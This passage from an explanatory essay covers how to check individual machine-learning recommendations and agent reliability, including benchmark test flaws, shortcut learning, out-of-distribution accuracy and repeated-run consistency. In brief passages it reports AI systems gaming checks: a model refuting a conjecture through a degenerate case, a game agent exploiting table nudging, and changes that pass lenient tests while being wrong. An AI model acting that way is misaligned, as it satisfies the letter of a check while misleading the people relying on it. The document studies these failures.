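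They tested RUE with small neural networks on eight standard data sets, predicting quantities such as house prices and concrete strength. They measured how well the score ranked predictions with large errors above the rest. RUE beat three other methods on most of the data sets. However, on data on a power plant's output, every method had an AUROC below 0.56, barely better than chance. A buyer would need to test the score on her own kind of data before relying on it.

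The size of H is another obstacle. H has a row and a column for each number in the model, so for a network with a million numbers, which is small by current standards, it would have a trillion entries. Schulam and Saria suggest approximations but do not test them.

### Disagreement among equally accurate models

Two models of the same kind, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can be about equally accurate but disagree about some cases. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) use this disagreement to decide which cases a person should review.

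For a yes-or-no question, each model gives a probability of "yes". Their consistency score is

|average probability − 0.5| − average change after a small alteration.

The first term is large when the models together clearly favor one outcome. Banerjee and colleagues calculate the second by slightly altering the numbers that encode the case and measuring how much each model's probability changes.

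Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and small alterations move them by 0.05 on average. The score is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. If the models give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and move by 0.08, the score is 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02. With a threshold of 0.2, the second case goes to a person. A case to which all three models gave 0.6 would also go to a person, because the score does not distinguish models that are all uncertain from models that disagree.

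Banerjee and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Every version's error rate was within three percentage points of the best. The check missed about 40% of the wrong answers with one version, about 25% with three, and about 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement came by the tenth version.

This approach required a good deal of human work. Banerjee and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of sentence pairs people reviewed would be no more than the models' error rate plus 15 percentage points. The 100 versions together were wrong on about 17% of pairs, so people could have had to review nearly a third of them.

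### Changes that should not matter

Users can also change something irrelevant in the input and see whether the answer stays the same. They don't need access to the training data or the model's internal numbers to do this. If the answer changes and the edit really was irrelevant, at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) applies such tests to seven openly available models that, like Jev, output only probabilities. Software can send such a model several questions about one case in a single request. For example, a nurse's program might ask how urgently a man with chest pressure needs treatment and include a second question to save time. The second question should not affect the answer to the first.

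Delaunay measures the effect in two ways. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the chosen answer changes. The total-variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' probabilities. If "immediate", "urgent" and "non-urgent" go from 50%, 40% and 10% to 35%, 55% and 10%, the distance is (0.15 + 0.15 + 0) / 2 = 0.15, and the answer flips from "immediate" to "urgent". Delaunay found that combining questions changed answers on some models, and that the output included no warning to the user.

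He also found that the separate "confidence" figure these models return is a fixed rescaling of the top option's probability, so a program that required both figures to be high would be applying the same check twice.

### Stable answers that are wrong

A wrong recommendation can pass every indirect check. The pneumonia models that linked asthma with a lower risk of death could have led to a recommendation to send a new patient with asthma home, and the checks might not have revealed the error. She would probably have resembled many patients in the data. Models trained on different samples of the records, or from different starting points, would mostly have learned the same pattern, and rewording her notes would not have removed it.

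Indirect checks are good at finding answers that depend on chance or irrelevant details, but poor at finding errors that the training data consistently support. Banerjee and colleagues point out that models can agree and still be wrong, so passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a check flags 80 of the wrong ones and 135 of the 900 right ones.

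| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Accepted | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

People review 215 recommendations, and 20 of the 785 accepted without review, or 2.5%, are wrong. If they reviewed 215 at random instead, about 10% of the rest would be wrong.

Banerjee and colleagues describe such a system by its risk, the share of wrong recommendations it fails to flag (here 20 of 100), and its cost, the share of right ones it flags (here 135 of 900). As with a confidence threshold, a stricter setting lowers the risk and raises the cost.

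In the example, people review about 2.7 recommendations for each error the check finds. If only 1% of the model's recommendations were wrong, the same check would flag about eight errors and 149 correct recommendations, or roughly 20 reviews per error. Reviewers who rarely find a mistake may stop looking carefully.

The example also assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. If they corrected only 60 of the 80, the system would end with 40 wrong recommendations in 1,000 instead of 20.

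### Running code against tests

Software developers can check many recommended changes to a program by running the changed program. For example, in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, an AI agent receives a description of a fault and the project's code from before the repair. A program then runs tests on the agent's change. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass if the agent has not broken something else.

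A developer who runs her project's tests on an agent's change learns something about that particular change, which she can't learn from an average score. But she learns only about what the tests cover, and tests can pass an incorrect change or reject a correct one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the problems, in which experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra features that the description left out. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other faults.

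OpenAI chose those 138 problems because one of its models had repeatedly failed to solve them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The 82 or so faulty problems are about 16% of the 500, and the unaudited problems may include more.

OpenAI advised developers to use a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that set's tasks are broken. Human reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks was tests that cover too little, so an incomplete repair passes. For somebody deciding whether to accept a change, a test that is too lenient is usually more dangerous than one that is too strict, because it lets a bad change into the program rather than wasting good work.

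### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Passing the tests may not be enough even when the tests are sound. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, also care whether others will be able to read and modify the code later. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes), 265 of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

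METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not repair the fault at all. Maintainers' judgements also vary. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and METR's estimate accounts for this. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, and the newest agents dated from late 2025.

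FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks from the company Cognition, is meant to build the maintainer's judgement into the check. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects and spent more than 40 hours on each task. A change that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero.

In one task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a condition for accepting the work. The model used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there.

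Some of the methods would help anyone reviewing an agent's work. FrontierCode runs the agent's new tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there cannot detect the fault. It also limits which files an agent may change. The task writers test the criteria by checking whether a deliberately wrong solution passes and whether a valid but unusual one fails.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on unstated requirements. For instance, if a request mentions a fault in one part of a program and the same fault exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent repairs both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The score includes partial credit for quality, so it is not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept.

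A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks, the model solution differs from the change the project adopted. While auditing the tasks, Cognition found a security hole in code one project was already using.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics has the strictest direct check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI models write a statement and its full proof, and a small program verifies every step. If the program accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms and any assumptions in the statement. But the program does not check whether the statement is the one a mathematician wanted to prove.

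In the conjecture study, Khaitan and colleagues excluded two correct answers for this reason. One conjecture was that, for every value of a constant a outside a certain range, every function satisfying a certain equation and some other conditions must have a simple quadratic form. The model chose a = 0, which turns the equation into 0 = 0. Every function satisfies that, so the model could offer (x² + y²)/2 + x⁴, which is not quadratic. This refuted the conjecture as written but showed nothing about the other values of a, which were the ones that mattered to the people who proposed it.

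The other conjecture was about a kind of generalised surface made of layers. The original required each layer to have a whole-number weight, but Khaitan and colleagues' version left this out. The model's counterexample used fractional weights.

To catch bad translations into Lean, one model turned each Lean statement back into English, and another compared the result with the original question. On an early draft, this check exposed a missing condition that would have left one theorem with an assumption nothing could satisfy, making the theorem true but uninformative. The check could not help with the two excluded answers, because their Lean statements matched the written questions. The mistake was in the questions, and finding it took someone who knew what the conjectures were meant to be.

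Readers also need to look at what a proof assumes. Lean's library still lacks much of the geometry these problems rely on, so several of the nine successful proofs take particular geometric facts as named assumptions. Lean confirms that the conclusions follow from those facts but does not check the facts themselves.

### Recommendations that nobody can test in advance

The main objection to relying on case-level checks is that many important recommendations cannot be tested directly. A doctor who chooses between two cancer treatments cannot try both on the same patient. Even afterwards, she sees only the result of the treatment she chose.

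Parts of such a recommendation can sometimes still be tested. A pharmacist can confirm that the dose is within safe limits and that the patient is not allergic to the drug. A laboratory can repeat a surprising blood test. These checks can rule out a bad recommendation, but they cannot show that the recommended treatment is the better of the two.

Indirect checks can help with the rest. Shahbazi and Asudeh give the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail with the help of a model that predicts whether the defendant will reoffend. If the distrust score shows that the training data contain few people like him, the judge has a specific reason to set the prediction aside, which she can state in her decision. She should then decide on other evidence, and should not take the score as a sign that the defendant is safe to release.

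A doctor who gets an unstable recommendation from a model can ignore it, order another test, ask a colleague, or start with the treatment that is easier to stop. A stable recommendation gives her only modest reassurance, as the patients with asthma show.

It is also harder to measure how well a check works in these settings. To establish that a check catches 80% of errors, researchers need past cases in which they know the right answer. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime on release. Researchers can test the check on defendants whom judges released, but judges considered those people safer, and the check may perform differently on the defendants they kept in jail.

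## Does good average performance carry over to the single case?

When nobody can test a recommendation directly, its user must rely on the model's record. Defenders of validation hold that a thorough enough record justifies acting on the recommendation. Critics reply that a record is an average, which may be a poor guide to a single case. Researchers can test part of this dispute by checking whether the models that do best on one set of cases also do best on another, and whether they do so throughout the second set or only on average.

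### Better on familiar data, usually better on new data

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues reported on more than 3,000 models. They trained many models on the same examples, then measured each model's accuracy on held-out cases from the same source and on cases from other settings, such as satellite photographs from later years or pictures from wildlife cameras at new sites. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points usually fell close to a straight line.

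For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, accuracy on familiar images accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected set. For 162 models trained on satellite images, the figure was 98.4%. Both figures were calculated with accuracy on a scale that stretches differences near 100%, so a rise from 84% to 98% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 84%. Old and simple methods followed the same linear trends as large neural networks.

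The models were often much less accurate on the new data, so a buyer cannot count on the advertised accuracy. But the better model usually remains better, which is what she needs to know to choose between them.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified account of why the order survives. Suppose that each case consists of a great many measurements. In the new data the useful signal shrinks by a factor α, the noise grows by a factor γ, and the typical measurements also move in some random direction. For simple classifiers, it is then very nearly true that

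Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to the stretched scale. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data falls to about 88%, and one with 90% falls to about 82%. Both get worse but they keep their order. The result requires the random direction to have nothing to do with what the models learned. If the change instead affects a cue on which the better models rely heavily, they can lose their lead.

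The line also had exceptions, such as Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals in which models look for breast cancer that has spread. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that accuracy on familiar data can even be inversely related to accuracy on new data. On the same tissue images, some models became more accurate at the familiar hospitals and less accurate at the new one as training went on. Teney and colleagues think earlier researchers missed such patterns because of the models they chose to compare. When Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for ten rounds, and plotted models from different starting points together,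 the pattern disappeared from their own results too. They found inverse relations to some extent in four of five other datasets.

### Searching for cases where the order reverses

Even when the line holds for the new cases as a whole, better models may do worse on some of them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method to look for such cases. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data is data unlike the training data.

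1. Train many models on the same familiar data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out familiar cases.
2. Run every model on every new case and record whether it was right.
3. Choose how many new cases to select, say S.
4. Find the S cases for which the correlation between the models' familiar accuracy and their accuracy on the selected cases is as low as possible.

A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and −1 that they lie exactly on a falling one. Nobody could try every possible set of cases, so the program gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to make

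correlation + λ × (S − sum of weights)²

as small as it can. The second term penalises selecting too many or too few cases, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The largest reversal was in chest X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of X-rays to decide whether an image showed anything abnormal, then tested them on 71,433 new images from a single institution. Across all the new images, the usual positive correlation held, at 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total), the correlation was −0.60.

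Two comparisons help rule out simpler explanations. One uses randomly selected images, to check whether any smaller set would give a different correlation. The other uses the images that models most often got wrong, to check whether the search had just collected hard images. A table in the paper's appendix gives the correlations for sets of different sizes.

| Images selected | By OODSelect | At random | Most often misclassified |
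|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The table lists −0.46 for 55,000 images, with a standard error of 0.14, while the paper's main chart shows −0.60. The direction of the relation is therefore more certain than its strength. The relation stayed positive for random sets. For the most misclassified images, it was moderately negative at some sizes but never close to −0.99.

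The reversed subset made up about half of a dataset of online comments, which models classified as toxic or harmless, but only 6% of a dataset of sketches.

### What a subset found by search can prove

A search through 71,433 images will always find some on which the better models did worse by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues searched with 60% of the models, chose the best settings with another 20%, and reported results for the remaining 20%. The reversal also appeared in that last group, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the models used in the search. It persisted in a weaker form when the search used one family of neural networks and the final test used another. The images therefore share something that models trained on this data tend to handle worse as they improve on familiar cases.

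However, the final test used new models on the same images, so it doesn't show that anyone could recognise such a case in a new patient. OODSelect needs the correct answer for every image, which a doctor consulting a model doesn't have. The visible differences between the subset and the rest are also modest. One group of conditions of the lining of the lungs was present in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all the new ones, so a doctor could infer little from such a condition about whether a patient's image belonged to the subset.

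A reversed order does not mean that the better model does badly, either. Suppose two models had the following accuracies.

| | 55,000 selected images | Other 16,433 images | All 71,433 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 78% | 50% | 71.6% |
| Model Y | 76% | 80% | 76.9% |

Model Y performs better than Model X overall but worse on 77% of the images. If a doctor knows only that her patient comes from this institution, she should use Model Y. If she somehow knew that the patient belonged to the selected group, she should prefer Model X, though Model Y would be only two percentage points worse.

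The 77% is easy to misread as well, because a correlation describes the selected images as a group, not each image. Images that every model gets right add to the size of the subset without contributing to the reversal. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the paper, argued in 2021 for validation over explanations. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes her as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This is possible, but a negative correlation doesn't establish it, because the model that ranks first on familiar data may not rank last on the subset.

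Salaudeen and colleagues attribute such reversals to shortcuts that work in the familiar data but mislead in the new. Wrong or ambiguous labels can also cause them, because a better model is less likely to reproduce a wrong label. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, followed single images through a series of increasingly accurate models and found examples of this. In one photograph labelled "Dalmatian", only the more accurate models detected a football, which led them away from the expected answer. Kaplun and colleagues conclude that faulty or ambiguous labels explain only some of these cases. They also assembled 1,000 photographs, with few labelling errors, on which models lost nearly 20 points of accuracy as they gained 20 on the standard test.

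It is also unclear how far the finding extends to general-purpose models. When Salaudeen and colleagues tried models trained on large collections of images and text, the correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. Those models had not been trained specifically on the "familiar" X-rays, so both sets may have been equally new to them, or both may have been in their training data. In the abstract of the conference version, they are suitably cautious, stating only that the positive line "can be" an artifact of averaging.

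### Models that pass the same test and then diverge

An earlier study by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that a good test result may not determine how a model behaves on other data. They trained ten models to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. The models performed similarly on the standard test, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration for the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration for the new one.

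D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The training data and the test are compatible with many models, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. A hospital that has validated one model on its own cameras therefore has good evidence about that model, but weaker evidence about a version the developer later retrains in exactly the same way.

### Running the same task again

A developer can give an AI agent the same task many times to see how well its average success rate predicts the result of a single attempt. A hospital cannot do this with a patient, because it cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

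Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. To measure consistency, they computed

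consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. Each task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

| | Average success | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 60% of the time | 60% | (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 60% of tasks always succeed, the rest never | 60% | 1 |

A user can learn which tasks to give the second agent but not which to give the first, as with Jacovi and Miller's two equally accurate models.

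With only five attempts per task, luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. An agent with a true 60% chance on every task would score about 0.23 on average rather than 0.04, because chance variation adds 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 5, or 0.19. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean good performance, since an agent that failed every task every time would score 1. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports failures that recurred from one attempt to the next on one class of analytical tasks, where 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task fully right on all three attempts.

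Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models, even after switching off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it. Their overall reliability score covers consistency, how well agents handle changed conditions, and how accurately they predict their own success. Over 24 months of releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Many agents handled simulated tool failures well but did worse when the instructions were reworded.

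Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the most recent models. The study used two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and one agent setup for each, so it does not measure agents in general.

Newer models still show a gap between occasional and dependable success, though its size varies widely. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program then checked the records, so an agent that issued the correct refund but also altered another customer's order failed.

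| | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

About 71% of Claude Opus 5's successes came from tasks that it passed on all 20 attempts, compared with 31% for Kimi-K3 and 21% for Qwen3.8-27B. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would pass only about three tasks in 10,000 on all 20 attempts. The three models' averages are fairly close, but a company that had seen one success would have much more reason to expect another from Claude Opus 5 than from Qwen3.8-27B.

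A single recorded run cannot show whether an agent will pass a given task reliably. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using a Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time, and the results of a single run did not show which 12 those were.

Some benchmarks instead report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which makes an inconsistent agent look better. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the standard way to estimate this chance by counting combinations of runs. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, nine of the ten possible pairs of runs include a success, so the estimated chance of at least one success in two attempts is 90%. Only three of the ten pairs consist of two successes, so the estimated chance of succeeding both times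 is 30%. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89% of the office tasks at least once in 20 attempts. That would be good enough for a mathematician with a proof checker, who can easily discard the failures, but not for a customer whose refund the agent sent to someone else.

### Would greater capability make reliability redundant?

Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can still fail in very different ways. One objection is that reliability might follow from better accuracy as models improve, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep producing harder ones.

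The objection is partly right. By the consistency formula, an agent with average success a must have a consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 60% success, consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1. At 90% it must be at least 0.64, and at 99% at least 0.96. Accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency only when it is very high, and the office tasks are evidence that strong models can still be well short of that level of accuracy.

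Accuracy weights all errors equally, even when it is very high. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks is a nuisance if it misnames a folder, but may be unusable if it deletes a shared drive.

### Validating on finer groups

Defenders of validation can reply that the problem is averaging too broadly, and that developers should report accuracy for smaller groups. This is good advice when there is reason to suspect that a model performs worse for a particular group, such as patients with implanted devices. But small groups contain few cases, so estimates of accuracy for them are less precise.

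If a model is right in 90 of 100 cases from a group, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 900 cases. Researchers need about 200 cases from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% accuracy in one and 80% in the other. If the accuracies are 90% and 85%, they need nearly 700 from each.

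The number of possible patient groups grows much faster than the number of patients available for testing. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a patient smokes or has diabetes, define 1,024 combinations. Even with 100,000 test patients, each combination would have fewer than 100 on average, and the rarer ones would have only a handful.

Using broader groups brings back the reference class problem. Suppose a model is right for 94% of women over 80, 82% of people with a pacemaker and 90% of patients at a certain hospital. An 83-year-old woman with a pacemaker is a patient at that hospital. The data may include only a dozen patients who share all three features, too few to tell which figure suits her best. The same shortage of cases limits multicalibration.

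Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model is equally accurate for every group and researchers test 100 groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they should expect about five to look different by chance. D'Amour and colleagues faced this problem with ten models that classify skin conditions and differed only in their random starting points. Accuracy varied more from one model to another on some skin types than it did overall. To see how much of this was noise, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the variation again. Chance could easily explain the result for one type with 437 images, and another type had only 109 images, too few for a reliable answer. For a type with 798 images, shuffled labels produced as much variation only about 3% of the time. But the researchers examined four types, and chance alone would produce a result like that in at least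 one of them about 11% of the time. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

Subdividing the data does not help with a group that is missing from it. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) reports tests of image classifiers on new varieties of familiar categories, much as a classifier trained to recognize dogs might be tested on an unfamiliar breed. On three of four datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points. Across all four, confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points and became less reliable for separating right answers from wrong ones. The confidence scores would therefore have given a user little warning that the model's past accuracy no longer applied.

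### Evidence that would settle the question for one use

Whether good average performance is enough depends on the user's alternatives. Suppose a hospital must decide whether to follow an X-ray model in every case or send some cases to a radiologist. If nobody can identify a group of patients for whom the radiologist does better, critics of relying on the average have no practical alternative to offer, even if the model's performance varies between patients in ways nobody has detected. They would need a rule that identifies such a group from information available before diagnosis and that still works for patients whose data weren't used to develop it.

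OODSelect could suggest where to look for the rule. The hospital could then test it on new patients in a randomised comparison, like any other rule for overruling a model. If the radiologist does no better than the model for the patients who meet the rule, the hospital should go back to following the model for them too.

Running an agent repeatedly on the company's own tasks gives direct evidence of its reliability. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the different measures of reliability separate and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. A combined score could hide a weak result on one measure behind a strong result on another, and a company eager to use the agent could wait for the results and then choose minimums that the agent had already met.

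The number of runs needed depends on how rare failure has to be. If the runs are independent, an agent with failure rate f succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, and 20 with a rate as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 successes in a row. The runs should also vary the wording of the request and the state of the records, because otherwise they test only one version of the task.

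Twenty successes may be enough for an agent that drafts replies for an employee to approve. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a person reviewing each output can catch failures before they do harm, whereas the failures of an agent that acts alone take effect immediately. A bank that lets an agent move money unsupervised would need far more than 299 clean runs, since a 1% failure rate would still mean, on average, ten wrong transfers in every thousand.

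## Does it matter if the model represents the problem differently from people?

Even a long run of successes is evidence only about the conditions in which it took place. A model's success under new conditions depends partly on its representation, the internal features and relations it uses to encode a problem. When people judge one another's competence, they can usually assume that the other person sees a problem roughly as they do, but a machine learning model may represent it differently.

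### How training rewards any cue that works

Training rewards a model for matching the correct labels but doesn't specify which features of a case it should use. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a model that must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds usually appear against water, so the background predicts the label even though it isn't part of the bird.

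Suppose half of the photographs show waterbirds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of photographs, and the bird's visible shape, which is sometimes blurred, indicates the right type in 90%. If the two kinds of mismatch are unrelated, the model that best fits the data gives the background a weight of ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, and the shape a weight of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. For a bird with a landbird's shape in front of water, the total is 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74 in favour of "waterbird", so the model gives that answer a probability of about 68%.

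That probability is correct for photographs like those in the training set, so a calibration test would not reveal a problem. But whenever the shape and the background suggest different types of bird, the model's answer follows the background. At a zoo where backgrounds are unrelated to the type of bird, its accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%, while a person who looked only at the shape would still be right 90% of the time.

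The background is a shortcut, like the word "Posting" in the religion classifier. Some shortcuts rely on correlations that exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water. Others rely on correlations created by how someone collected the data, as when one photographer took and signed all the waterbird pictures. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the user's purpose. The bird would be the shortcut if she wanted to classify habitats, because the background would then be the right feature to use.

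Models tend to learn a shortcut when it is simpler or less noisy than the intended feature. Very large models are especially prone to this, because they can memorise the few training cases where the shortcut fails.

### Clever Hans classifiers

Researchers also call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. Hans was responding to slight changes in the questioner's expression, and he could not answer when the questioner's face was hidden.

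Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found similar behaviour in image classifiers. They compared a neural network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test scores on categories such as "horse" and "car". For each photograph, they divided the classifier's output among the pixels and highlighted those with the largest shares.

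The network's output for "horse" depended mostly on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's depended mostly on a small tag in the corner naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. When the researchers added it to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The neural network also used a shortcut, relying partly on the borders of images to recognise aeroplanes. It needed square images, so software filled in the borders, and in aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the highlighted pictures, and found it only with a program that grouped similar ones. People can therefore miss shortcuts like this, or like the snow behind the wolves in the husky experiment, even when they are looking for them.

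A strange strategy can still be a good one. Another network in the same study scored better than people at a pinball video game without using the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch. That much nudging would soon have ended the turn on a real machine, but the video game allowed it, so the strategy was sound as long as the game stayed the same.

### Tests made for people

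Exams for people rely on people misunderstanding things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and when writing one, so a single question can expose the misunderstanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why a short exam can establish that a person understands a concept, and that the same exam may not establish it for a language model.

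"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every relevant statement or example into valid and invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any person who answers all of them correctly will also apply the concept correctly everywhere else. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misapplies the concept elsewhere.

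Mancoridis and colleagues say that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do, but their formal argument requires less. An exam can be valid for a model that makes very strange mistakes, provided those mistakes also make it fail the exam. Mistakes that people never make are dangerous because nobody thought to write questions that would catch them.

To measure how common such mistakes are, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then judged whether given examples fitted each concept, wrote examples of their own and edited existing ones. 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The table gives the share of later answers that were wrong when the model had defined the concept correctly.

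| | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

A model that guessed would get half of the judging questions wrong. The published rates for that task are twice those in the table, because the researchers rescaled them so that guessing scores 1.

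In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then identified the error. A person who could explain the scheme and spot the error would be very unlikely to make it.

It is less clear that all the mistakes are unlike people's, because students often recite definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this and tried a stricter keystone, which also required a model to judge several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. To the objection that the tasks were simply too hard, the researchers reply with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than a measured human score.

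A second experiment has the same difficulty. Models wrote new questions about a concept, answered some correctly and some deliberately wrongly, and then graded the answers. About 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. In one example, a model correctly said that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked its own answer wrong. Many people who know what a cousin is would also be confused by these relationships.

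The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do much better. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a related weakness. The researchers made definitions of technical terms false and asked several models to judge them. All the models accepted 69 of the false definitions. In 78 cases, both models that reason before answering accepted a false definition that at least one of the others rejected.

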